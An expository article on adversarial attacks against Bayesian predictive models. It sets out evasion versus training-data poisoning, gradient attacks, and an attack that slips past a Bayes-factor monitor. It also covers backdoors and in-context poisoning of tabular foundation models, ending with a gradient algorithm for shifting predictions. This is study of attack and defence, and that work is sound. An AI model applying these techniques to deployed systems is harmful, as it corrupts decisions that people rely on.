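# Evasion attacks on Bayesian predictive models, and how they differ from poisoning the training data

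## Bayesian prediction and adversarial inputs

A Bayesian predictive model answers a query with a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, which it computes by averaging over many settings of its parameters instead of relying on a single best setting, as an ordinary model does. Such models are useful in fields like medicine and finance, where the uncertainty of a forecast can matter about as much as the forecast itself. In an evasion attack, the attacker deliberately changes the query at prediction time to shift the distribution toward a result they want, whereas a poisoning attack shifts it by changing the training data. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, which developed mostly around non-Bayesian classifiers. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) still describes the Bayesian case as underexplored.

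### From data to a predictive distribution

The model starts from a likelihood π(y|x,γ), which is the probability of outcome y for input x if the parameters had the value γ, and a prior π(γ), which states how plausible each value of γ is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood of the training data D:

π(γ|D) ∝ π(D|γ) π(γ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data. For a new input x, every γ gives its own prediction, and the predictive distribution is the average of these predictions with the posterior as weights:

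π(y|x,D) = ∫ π(y|x,γ) π(γ|D) dγ

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) uses the full posterior distribution over γ. An ordinary neural network is the special case in which the posterior puts all its probability on a single value of γ.

The posterior is usually hard to compute, even though its formula is short. The ∝ sign leaves out a normalising constant, the evidence, which is an integral over all parameter values. *Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2021 introduction, attributes the difficulty of the posterior to that integral. Some simple models with convenient priors avoid the problem, but neural networks do not. Their predictive integral has no closed form, and it runs over a posterior with millions of dimensions and many separate peaks.

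There are two usual ways round this. One can draw samples γ₁, …, γ_M from the posterior and average the M predictions. Or one can use variational inference, which picks a simpler family of distributions (often Gaussians) and searches by optimisation for the member closest to the posterior. Three methods recur in the experiments on attacks:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior density; the samples are exact in the limit, but a single one can cost tens of thousands of passes through the training data.
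- Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derived as a form of variational inference, switches off random units of a network at prediction time, runs the same input through several times and averages the results.
- Deep ensembles, from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), average several separately trained networks, and the paper offers them as a non-Bayesian alternative.

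In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 of Google's TPU chips to test how closely less computationally demanding methods approximate the true posterior. Deep ensembles, though labelled non-Bayesian, gave predictive distributions closer to HMC's than standard variational inference did, but all the less demanding methods differed visibly from HMC. Most networks are too large for this check. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. An experiment that breaks a "Bayesian" network has therefore usually broken an approximation to one, and it takes some care to tell whether the weakness comes from the approximation or from Bayesian inference itself.

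### A running example: linear regression with known noise

In one model all of this fits on a few lines. Let the outcome be y = x·β plus normal noise whose variance σ² is known, and let the prior on the coefficients β be normal with mean μ₀ and precision matrix Λ₀. (A precision matrix is the inverse of a covariance matrix, so large entries mean little doubt.) With the n training inputs stacked in a matrix X and their outcomes in a vector Y, the posterior on β is again normal, with

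Λ_n = Λ₀ + XᵀX/σ²

μ_n = Λ_n⁻¹(Λ₀μ₀ + XᵀY/σ²)

and the predictive distribution for a new input x is normal with

mean = x·μ_n

variance = σ² + xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x

Arce and colleagues call Λ_n a covariance matrix at one point, but their own derivation makes it a precision.

The first term of the variance, σ², is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcome that remains however much data there is. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a model of coin flips, for which 50/50 is the best possible prediction after any number of flips. The second term, xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x, is epistemic uncertainty, which reflects doubt about β and shrinks with more data.

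Arce and colleagues simulate a case with two independent standard normal covariates, true coefficients −1 and 2, noise variance 1 and a standard normal prior on each coefficient. With n training points, XᵀX is roughly n times the identity matrix, so the epistemic term at x = (1, 1) is roughly 2/(n+1). This is about 0.18 for ten training points and about 0.002 for a thousand. The aleatoric term is 1 in both cases.

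An attacker who can change only x cannot alter the aleatoric term, σ², because it does not depend on x. The epistemic term is quadratic in x, so doubling x quadruples it, and it grows fastest in directions in which the training inputs varied little. The aleatoric term is fixed only because the model assumes constant noise. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) describes the common design for regression, in which the network has an extra output that predicts the noise level from x. In such a model, an altered input can change the aleatoric term too.

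### Splitting uncertainty over classes

A classifier has no variance to split, so the usual measure is predictive entropy, a single number for how spread out the class probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and an even split between two classes has entropy 1. Entropy on its own doesn't show where the spread comes from, but a standard identity from information theory divides it:

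predictive entropy = expected data uncertainty + mutual information

Expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual posterior draws, and it stands for the aleatoric part. Mutual information is what remains, the extent to which the draws disagree, and it stands for the epistemic part. Suppose there are just two draws and two classes, A and B:

| Probability of A in each draw | Averaged prediction for A | Predictive entropy | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
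|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 50% and 100% | 75% | 0.81 bit | 0.5 bit | 0.31 bit |

The first two rows give the same averaged prediction and the same entropy. In the first row, both draws describe a fair coin. In the second, each draw puts all its probability on a different class, so a single true label would show which draw was right. Smith and Gal interpret mutual information in this way, as the amount one would learn about the parameters from seeing the label of x. The third row is a mixed case that *JUCAL* (2026) singles out, where the uncertainty is about how noisy the outcome is.

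*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) derives the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by treating the class probabilities as a random variable, and *JUCAL* still describes mutual information as the widely adopted measure of epistemic uncertainty. Expected data uncertainty is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. An attacker who forces the entropy of a prediction close to zero therefore also forces the epistemic signal close to zero.

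### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though a person could hardly tell it from a natural one. Researchers make this precise by fixing a perturbation budget ε and allowing the attacker any x′ in the norm ball ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε around the original input x. The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. The meaning of ε therefore depends on the norm chosen. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, standard for the 784-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, permits a change with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4.

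Small changes to many input coordinates can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model. If the output depends on w·x and the attacker adds η to the input, w·x changes by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker increases w·x the most by changing every coordinate by ε, each with the sign of its weight. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n coordinates with average absolute weight m. It therefore grows with the number of coordinates even when ε is fixed, so a thousand changes of 0.01, against weights of 0.1, produce a shift of 1. In the regression example, w is μ_n.

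The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same recipe to any differentiable model. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and takes one step of the full size:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL)

For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst case. In the 2014 experiments, the error rate of a logistic regression that separated threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network of the period misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on altered inputs.

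Networks are not linear, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step projects the result back into the ball:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a large part of why PGD became the standard attack for testing robustness. But if a numerical fault or a defensive trick makes the gradients vanish, PGD fails and the model looks safe when it isn't.

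To attack a Bayesian model, the attacker uses the loss of the averaged prediction, estimated from a few posterior draws. Feng and colleagues use ten draws per step. An attacker who wants a particular outcome replaces the loss with the distance between the averaged prediction and that outcome, then changes the input step by step to reduce it.

### Comparing distributions and declining to answer

When the goal is a whole distribution, "distance to the outcome" needs a definition. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p:

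KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) dy

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions, p with mean m_A and variance s_A², q with mean m and variance v, it has a closed form:

KL(p‖q) = ½ [log(v/s_A²) + (s_A² + (m_A − m)²)/v − 1]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is not symmetric. If p and q are normal distributions with equal means and variances of 4 and 1, KL(p‖q) is 0.81 and KL(q‖p) is 0.32, using natural logarithms. The order affects which mismatches are penalised most. Arce and colleagues put the attacker's target distribution first and the model's predictive distribution second, which penalises a predictive distribution that has almost no mass where the target has plenty. Variational inference puts the approximation first and the posterior second, which penalises an approximation that has mass where the posterior has little. As Smith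 and Gal point out, the approximation therefore tends to fit only one peak of the posterior and to be too narrow.

Selective prediction makes these uncertainty figures useful in operation. The system answers when its uncertainty, typically predictive entropy, is at or below a threshold τ, and refuses otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani imagine a post office that sorts letters by machine and hands the uncertain ones to a clerk. If the uncertainty is informative, accuracy on the inputs the system answers should rise as τ decreases.

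### Why altered inputs might raise uncertainty

The hope that Bayesian models would cope with adversarial inputs comes from the overconfidence of ordinary networks. A network with a single setting of its weights extrapolates, and Gal and Ghahramani sketch how it can assign a class probability of 1 to a point far from all the training data. A posterior over the weights should reduce this overconfidence, because networks drawn from it must make similar predictions near the training data, but their predictions can differ far away.

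Smith and Gal hypothesize that natural images occupy a thin, curved region in the space of all possible pixel values, and that an adversarial change moves an image off this region, where the model's extrapolation is unconstrained. The altered input should then be unfamiliar to the model, so mutual information should rise, and a threshold on it could catch the attack. They had some evidence that mutual information behaves this way, from an experiment that blended pairs of MNIST digits halfway. Averaging the pixels gave a ghostly overlay unlike any digit, while blending inside an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) gave a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was high only for the overlays. Feng and colleagues, who later tested the expectation of built-in robustness, grant that it was reasonable.

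Unlike a blend, which is far from both of its parents, an adversarial input can be close to the original. In the regression example with a thousand training points, μ_n is close to (−1, 2), so the prediction at x = (1, 1) is about 1. An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 changes the input to x′ = (0.9, 1.1) and raises the prediction to about 1.3. The epistemic variance only rises from 0.00200 to 0.00202, so a threshold on uncertainty would not separate the two inputs in practice.

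Smith and Gal identified two other problems. Most attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, which also lowers predictive entropy and therefore the upper bound on mutual information. They also mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across the autoencoder's compressed space and found holes, regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network still labelled them with high confidence. They suspected that the approximation caused these holes, because a single dropout network covers only the area around one peak of the posterior. A small ensemble of such networks did fill in some of the holes.

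## Changing the input or changing the training data: two threat models

A Bayesian prediction depends on the query x and the training data D, and an attacker might be able to change either. An evasion attack replaces x with x′ in the predictive distribution π(y|x,D). Each parameter value γ gives its prediction for the wrong input, but the posterior π(γ|D) that weights those predictions is unchanged. A poisoning attack replaces D with D′. The query is genuine, but the weights come from π(γ|D′) and stay wrong for later queries.

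### Both attacks in a linear regression

In the regression with known noise, the predictive mean is x·μ_n, where μ_n is the posterior mean of the coefficients. Suppose that evasion adds r to the input and poisoning adds δ to the coefficients. The new prediction is

(x + r)·(μ_n + δ) = x·μ_n + r·μ_n + x·δ + r·δ

Evasion on its own contributes r·μ_n, poisoning on its own contributes x·δ, and r·δ appears only if the attacker does both.

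In the earlier example, with μ_n close to (−1, 2) and x = (1, 1), the evasion step r = (−0.1, 0.1) added 0.3 to the prediction. A poisoning attack that raises the first coefficient by 0.3, so that δ = (0.3, 0), also adds 0.3 at this x. Together they add 0.57 rather than 0.6, because r·δ is −0.03.

Since r changed only one input, the evasion attacker has to gain access to the next query and alter it too. The poisoned coefficients remain in place and add 0.3 times the first covariate, which is −0.6 at (−2, 1) and 0 at (0, 1). Poisoning therefore affects every query except those at right angles to δ, but it doesn't push them all in the same direction, and an attacker who cares about a single query may cause changes elsewhere that reveal the attack.

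More training data makes poisoning harder and does little against evasion. If the attacker changes the outcome of one training record x_i by Δ, the formula for μ_n gives

δ = Λ_n⁻¹x_i Δ/σ²

With a thousand training points, Λ_n is roughly 1,001 times the identity matrix, so raising the first coefficient by 0.3 through a record at (1, 0) requires an outcome that is wrong by about 300. With ten training points, an error of 3.3 is enough. The evasion shift r·μ_n is about 0.3 in both cases. The protection from a larger training set disappears if the attacker controls a fixed share of the records instead of a fixed number, because the number of poisoned records then grows in proportion to the number of clean ones.

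False outcomes alone cannot change the predictive variance, σ² + xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x, in this model, because Λ_n depends on the training inputs and not on their outcomes. An attacker can change the variance by deleting or copying records. If someone duplicates all thousand records, the epistemic term, xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x, falls by about half, although the copies contain no new information.

### Access, budgets and traces

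| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The query | The training data, or a source that feeds them |
| Timing | At prediction time | Before the model computes its posterior |
| Predictions affected | The altered query | Potentially every later query |
| Persistence | None: each query needs a new attack | Until someone restores the data and recomputes the posterior |
| Budget | Distance ε between x and x′ | Number of altered records B |
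| Knowledge in the white-box case | The model and its posterior | The model, the prior and the training data |
| Traces | The altered query, if the system keeps a log | Altered, missing or duplicated records |

Evasion suits attackers who already supply the input. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan application that someone alters until a model approves it. The applicant doesn't need access to the lender's records. Poisoning requires that access, but once the attacker has changed the records, other people's ordinary queries will produce wrong answers without any further action from the attacker.

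Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe a poisoning attack by giving each training record X_i a whole-number weight w_i. A weight of 1 leaves the record alone, 0 deletes it, and 3 keeps three copies. The posterior becomes

π_w(γ|D) ∝ π(γ) ∏ᵢ π(X_i|γ)^(w_i)

The budget B limits the sum of |w_i − 1| over all records, and L caps the weight w_i of any one record. Deleting a record uses 1 unit of B, and keeping three copies uses 2. With L = 1, the attacker can only delete records. In later work by Caballero and others, the attacker can instead alter the values inside the records.

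A poisoning budget of ten records cannot be converted into an evasion budget of ε = 0.5, so comparing which attack does more damage "at the same budget" has no clear meaning. One can still compare whether a given attacker could stay within each budget in practice.

An attack that only deletes and copies records leaves no false values, so checking the records individually won't reveal it. A search for duplicates will find the copies, but detecting a deletion may require a backup or an independent count. Evasion doesn't change the training data, so an auditor who recomputes the posterior will get the same result as before. Any evidence is in the query log, and recognising it requires some idea of what the true query should have been.

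Carreau and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the form of the model and the data behind it, gray-box if the attacker knows part of this, and black-box if the attacker knows none of it. Someone who knows the prior, the likelihood and the training data can compute the posterior, which is what a white-box evasion attack needs. But someone who has only posterior draws can't tell from them which records produced them. Full knowledge is a worst case for the defender under both attacks, though Arce and colleagues find that evasion often still works with partial knowledge.

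### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want a particular number, distribution or decision. To target a number, Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a function g(x,y) and bring its expected value under the predictive distribution as close as possible to a target G*. If g is y, this expected value is the predictive mean, but g can also be a profit or a utility. To target a distribution, the attacker specifies the desired distribution π_A(y) and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it.

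In the poisoning attacks of Carreau and colleagues, the target distribution is over parameters, not outcomes, so an attacker who wants certain forecasts must work out which posterior would produce them. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) object that attackers rarely care about the whole posterior. Their version lets the attacker set targets for a few posterior averages, such as the mean of one regression coefficient, and leave the rest unspecified.

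An attacker who wants to change a decision needs to change even less. A Bayesian decision maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, so the attacker only has to make the wrong action score highest. In *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021), an advertising company forecasts the traffic to a web page to decide whether to place an advertisement there. The advertisement costs 100 and each visitor brings in 0.95, so the company should pay only if it expects more than about 105 visitors. Without an attack, the forecast is about 80. To make the company waste its money, an attacker needs to raise the forecast to just above 105, and gains nothing by raising it further. The same forecast error of 26 would not change the decision if the company expected 200 visitors.

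Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas show that changing a decision fits their poisoning framework. Expected utilities are averages over the posterior, so changing a decision means changing the sign of the differences between a few of them.

### Small changes and undetected changes

Attackers usually want to avoid notice, and most work on evasion models this by restricting the altered input to a norm ball around the original. This is reasonable for images, since people tend to overlook small changes in pixel values, but it is a poor description of what a bank or a forecaster would notice.

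A norm ball contains impossible inputs. Djilani and colleagues test a credit dataset, LCLD, whose 28 features must satisfy 9 non-linear constraints, and a hospital dataset, WIDS, with 186 features and 31 linear constraints. A simple validation rule would reject a record that breaks a constraint, however close it is to a real record, so their attacks must satisfy the constraints as well as the distance limit. Doubling the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 hardly changed the results except on WIDS, which suggests that distance was not the main obstacle on the other datasets.

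The other problem is that a small change can be conspicuous. Naveiro considers a forecaster who checks each new observation y_t against the model with a ratio known as a Bayes factor:

H_t = p(y_t | past data, current model) / p(y_t | past data, alternative model)

A low H_t means that the alternative model predicted the observation better. The monitor also multiplies these ratios over runs of consecutive observations and takes the lowest product among all runs ending at the current one, V_t = H_t · min(1, V_{t−1}). It raises an alarm when V_t falls below a threshold. Five observations with a ratio of 0.6 each would pass individually, but their product is 0.08.

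Naveiro tests two attacks against this monitor. A supermarket uses 70 days of sales to decide how much of a product to stock for a weekend, and the best quantity is 136 units. The attacker can falsify the last three weeks of sales and wants the supermarket to stock no more than 116. (The paper calls this a cut of at least 20%, but it is about 15%.) The first attack finds the smallest change in ℓ2 norm that achieves the goal. The second ignores the size of the change and keeps the monitor's lowest value as high as possible. Both bring the order down to 116 units, but only the first sets off the alarm. The second lowers the recorded weekend sales gradually over three weekends, so the model adapts to what looks like a real decline in demand.

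Although this is a single simulated case with an attacker who knows the monitor, it shows that the smallest attack and the least detectable attack can differ. A norm bound limits how far the attacker can move the data, but detection depends on how the result compares with what the defender expects.

### Models without inputs, and backdoors

Evasion is impossible when a model has no input x for an attacker to alter. For example, a statistician who estimates an average from a list of measurements has a posterior π(γ|D) and perhaps a prediction π(y|D) for the next measurement, neither of which depends on an x. Carreau and colleagues define their poisoning attack for a general setting in which the data need not divide into inputs and outcomes, so poisoning applies to a much wider range of Bayesian analyses than evasion does.

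A backdoor requires access to both the training data and the input. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. In the regression formula, the effect of a backdoor comes from r·δ. Suppose the example has a third covariate that is always 0 in clean data. The clean data contain no information about its coefficient, which keeps its prior mean of 0 and prior variance of 1. The attacker adds nine records with inputs (0, 0, 1) and outcome 5. This raises the coefficient's posterior mean to 4.5, so δ = (0, 0, 4.5). Predictions for clean queries stay the same because x·δ is 0. The trigger r = (0, 0, 1) would add nothing to the prediction without the poisoned records, but with them it adds 4.5.

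The nine records also reduce the variance of the third coefficient from 1 to 0.1, so the trigger adds much less epistemic uncertainty to a query than it would have before the attack. If the attacker gives the nine records the outcome 0 instead, the coefficient stays at 0, and the backdoor makes the model more certain about a strange input without changing its point prediction.

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor that targets the confidence of large language models, and presents it as the first of its kind. These models had no posterior over their weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution* (2022) argues that standard backdoors work badly on BNNs, because the outputs are uncertain and a targeted attack needs a reliable result. It adds that one common technique, which merges a small trigger-detecting network into the victim's network,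 fails because a BNN has distributions instead of fixed weights. The regression example suggests that uncertainty is less of an obstacle when the attacker plants the backdoor through the training data, since enough poisoned records make the posterior confident.

There is some evidence of this effect in neural networks. *PSBD* (2024) measured Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset after training a network on partly poisoned images. Under most of the attacks, the poisoned images had clearly lower average uncertainty than the clean ones. Under the Adaptive-Blend attack, their uncertainty was slightly higher, which may be partly because that attack poisoned 1% of the images and the others poisoned 10%.

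### Forecasts that update on each observation

In the advertising example, the attacker is an insider who adds fake visits during the last 20 of 500 time steps. The company's model updates its posterior after each step, and the decision depends on a forecast for step 550. The fake visits reverse the decision without triggering the monitor.

This attack has the timing of evasion, because the model is already in use and the attacker tampers with live readings. But every false reading goes into D and changes the posterior, which makes the attack poisoning. Its persistence is between that of evasion and poisoning. In a dynamic model, the parameters can drift over time, so old observations gradually lose influence and the effect of the fake visits fades once the attacker stops.

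The same tampering would be evasion against a different forecaster, an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value from the most recent ones. If its parameters are fixed after training, those recent values are its input x, and changing them does not change the posterior. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) applied gradient attacks to an autoregressive model that Amazon offered in its SageMaker toolkit. The field's terminology is inconsistent here. Naveiro describes earlier work by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford in which the attacker alters the observations that a known autoregressive model receives, and the title of that earlier work calls this data poisoning.

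A forecaster may also use recent values as inputs and later refit its parameters on them. A false reading then shifts the next forecast by r·μ_n and, after the refit, every later forecast by x·δ.

### When the data set is itself an input

Amortised Bayesian inference does the most demanding computation in advance, by simulating many data sets from known parameters and training a network to output the posterior for any data set. The definition in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) specifies that a new data set requires no further training or additional approximation algorithm. The observed data D are an input to the network, just as an image is an input to a classifier, so an attacker can use the same gradient methods on them.

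Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for small changes to the observed data that would move the network's posterior as far as possible. They trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of six benchmark tasks and attacked 10,000 held-out data sets per task. On every task except a linear Gaussian one, the adversarial changes moved the posterior several orders of magnitude further than random changes of the same size, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

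The posterior should move somewhat when the data change, but a small change in the data normally moves the true posterior only a little, and data simulated from the true posterior should resemble the altered observations. In these experiments, data simulated from the network's posterior resembled neither the original nor the altered observations. For some of the tasks, Gloeckler and colleagues also computed the true posterior by sampling and confirmed that the network's version was poor. The successful changes differed from one network to another on the same task, which also suggests that the network causes most of the error. One epidemic task may be a partial exception. Its altered data contained a late rise in infections that the simulator could not have produced, so no posterior under that model would have fitted them well.

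These attacks are evasion from the network's side, since its weights and training simulations stay intact, but they are poisoning from the statistician's side, since the observations are false. A defender needs to know whether the error lies in the data or in the network's approximation of the posterior. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) detects errors in the approximation by drawing samples from the network's posterior and reweighting them with the actual likelihood. Small adversarial changes had little effect on the network, but a different form of attack succeeded. On the resulting example, the sample efficiency fell to 0.006%, a clear sign that the network's posterior was wrong. The same check would miss an ordinary poisoning attack, because the inference would be correct for the false data.

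Developers train prior-fitted networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, on large numbers of synthetic tables. At prediction time, the user supplies a query row x and a table of labelled rows D, called the context, and the network approximates π(y|x,D) in a single pass. Evasion and poisoning can therefore both happen at prediction time and through the same interface, but they still differ in whether the attacker changes x (evasion) or D (poisoning).

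Djilani and colleagues changed only the query, using full knowledge of the network and its context. On the credit dataset, the attack reduced the share of positive cases classified correctly from 59.7% to 9.0% for the second version of TabPFN and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. The most robust of the specialised networks still classified 52.6% correctly.

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked newer versions of both networks by changing the context and leaving the query unchanged. The attack replaces one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target query that carry the wrong label. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network but must know the query in advance and be able to write to the table. On 30 datasets, with contexts of up to 2,400 rows, a single mislabeled copy reversed an average of 65% of TabPFN's previously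 correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's. Three mislabeled copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the effect came from the wrong label, not the duplication.

Performance on the other rows hardly changed, whereas poisoning in the regression example affected nearly every query. The difference comes from how flexible the model is. A linear model has one set of coefficients for all inputs, so a false record can change one prediction only by changing many, while a flexible model can give a different answer in one small region. Alparslan also trained conventional models on the poisoned tables, and the same attack almost always succeeded against a random forest and hardly ever against a logistic regression.

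Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to this risk. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a poisoning attack aimed at overall performance lowered TabPFN's average score on 49 classification datasets from 0.854 to 0.828. It lowered the score of XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, from 0.828 to 0.782. One poisoned row can be enough to reverse a chosen prediction, even though TabPFN appears to resist poisoning well when judged by these averages alone.

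Poisoning a live context also leaves fewer traces than poisoning a trained model. As Alparslan points out, the attacker can delete the false row after the system makes its prediction. The table is then missing at most the row the attacker overwrote, and there is no altered posterior to examine. An investigator could reconstruct the attack only if the system had saved the context with each prediction.

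## Attacks that move a point prediction

People who use a Bayesian model often act on one number from its predictive distribution, such as expected sales or expected profit. Arce and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, start with an evasion attack on a number of this kind. As before, the attacker wants to bring the expected value of a chosen function g(x,y) close to a target G*. At the altered input x′, this expected value is

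μ(x′) = E[g(x′,y)] = ∫∫ g(x′,y) π(y|x′,γ) π(γ|D) dy dγ

With Euclidean distance as the measure of closeness, the attacker minimises

J(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − G*‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The objective penalizes overshooting G* as much as falling short of it. An attacker who wants the highest possible prediction can set G* above any value the attack can reach, and the search will then use the whole budget.

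### What the attacker can target

| g(x,y) | μ(x′) | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| y | Predictive mean | 3 |
| 0.95y − 100 | Expected profit | Just above 0 |
| 1 if y > 7.5, otherwise 0 | Probability that y exceeds 7.5 | 0.9 |
| A vector with 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere | Class probabilities | 1 for a chosen class, 0 for the rest |

The second row is the profit in Naveiro's advertising example, where the attacker has to turn an expected loss of 24 into a small gain. With the last row, an attacker can make a classifier as uncertain as possible by targeting equal probabilities for all classes.

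Arce and colleagues also list quantiles as possible targets. A quantile isn't the expected value of any fixed g, but the third row can be used to move one. To move the median to 7.5, for example, the attacker sets the probability of exceeding 7.5 to one half.

### The gradient

By the chain rule,

∇J(x′) = 2(μ(x′) − G*)ᵀ ∇μ(x′)

The factor μ(x′) − G* measures how far the prediction is from the target, and ∇μ(x′) gives the direction of input change that raises the prediction fastest. Their product is zero when the prediction reaches the target, but also where μ is flat, so a search can stall before the attack succeeds.

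In the integral for μ, x′ appears in g and in the likelihood. It does not appear in the posterior, because evasion leaves the training data alone. The product rule therefore gives two terms, π∇g and g∇π, where π is short for π(y|x′,γ). The derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π/π, allows us to write ∇π as π∇log π. Both terms then contain the factor π, and the integral is an expectation again:

∇μ(x′) = E[∇g(x′,y) + g(x′,y) ∇log π(y|x′,γ)]

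The expectation is over γ from the posterior and y from the likelihood. An attacker can estimate it by drawing pairs (γ, y) and averaging the bracketed term, without needing a formula for the predictive distribution. Statisticians call this the log-derivative trick or the score function estimator.

We can check this on the linear regression with known noise. With g = y, the gradient of the log-likelihood is (y − x′·β)β/σ². Multiplying by y and averaging over the noise gives β, and averaging β over the posterior gives μ_n. Differentiating the predictive mean x′·μ_n directly gives the same answer.

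The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which requires the likelihood and g to vary smoothly enough with x′. A neural network with normal noise usually meets this condition. A model built from decision trees doesn't, because each tree's prediction is constant in x′ except at jumps, so the sampled gradients are zero almost everywhere.

The estimate can be very noisy. With σ² = 1, μ_n = (−1, 2) and a predictive mean of −0.5, the second component of ∇μ is 2, but a single-draw estimate of it has a standard deviation of about 3. The attacker therefore needs about 900 draws to reduce the standard error to 0.1. Arce and colleagues point out that reparameterisation works better for this model. If we write y = x′·β + σz, where z is standard normal noise that doesn't depend on x′, the derivative of y with respect to x′ in each draw is β. With 700 training points, each coefficient of β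 has a standard deviation of only about 0.04.

The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the two estimators on simple test functions. The score function estimator had higher variance for quadratic functions, but could have lower variance for sharply peaked ones. Unlike the score function estimator, reparameterisation requires a differentiable g, so it can't handle the threshold function in the table above.

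The survey recommends subtracting a constant from g in the score term. This leaves the term's expectation unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero, and it can reduce the term's variance. For example, with a predictive mean of 6 and a noise variance of 1, subtracting 6 reduces the term's variance by a factor of 19. The published attack does not subtract a constant.

For a classifier, the attacker doesn't need to sample y, because each posterior draw gives the probability of every class. The gradient of the averaged class probabilities is then the average of ordinary network gradients.

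### Why the two factors need separate samples

The gradient of J is a product of two expectations. If the attacker estimates both from the same N draws, the product of the estimates is biased by their covariance.

In the regression example with σ² = 1, g = y and a predictive mean of m, this covariance is about mβ/N for the score function estimator. The estimated gradient then averages zero at

m = G* · N/(N + 1)

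and not at m = G*. With a target of 3, a search that reuses ten draws for both factors settles around 2.73, and one that reuses a single draw settles around 1.5. More iterations don't help, because the error is in the average gradient. With independent draws the covariance is zero, and the search settles around 3 even if each estimate is rough.

*Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent* (Wang, Fang and Liu, 2014) describes the general problem. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent assumes an objective that is linear in the sampling probabilities, and a function such as the square of an expectation is not. Its solution is to keep a running estimate of the inner expectation and update it with a separate step size. The point attack can use a simpler method because the derivative of the square, 2(μ − G*), is linear in μ, so an unbiased estimate of μ gives an unbiased estimate of the derivative.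 The derivative of a logarithm is not linear, so the attack on the full predictive distribution needs a more elaborate estimator.

### Algorithm 1

The attack, which Arce and colleagues call Algorithm 1, starts at the true input x and repeats five steps:

1. Draw N parameter values from the posterior, draw an outcome for each at the current x′, and average g to estimate μ(x′).
2. Draw M new pairs and average ∇g + g∇log π to estimate ∇μ(x′).
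3. Multiply the two estimates, as in the formula for ∇J(x′).
4. Move x′ against this gradient by a step of size η.
5. If x′ is now outside the budget, project it back.

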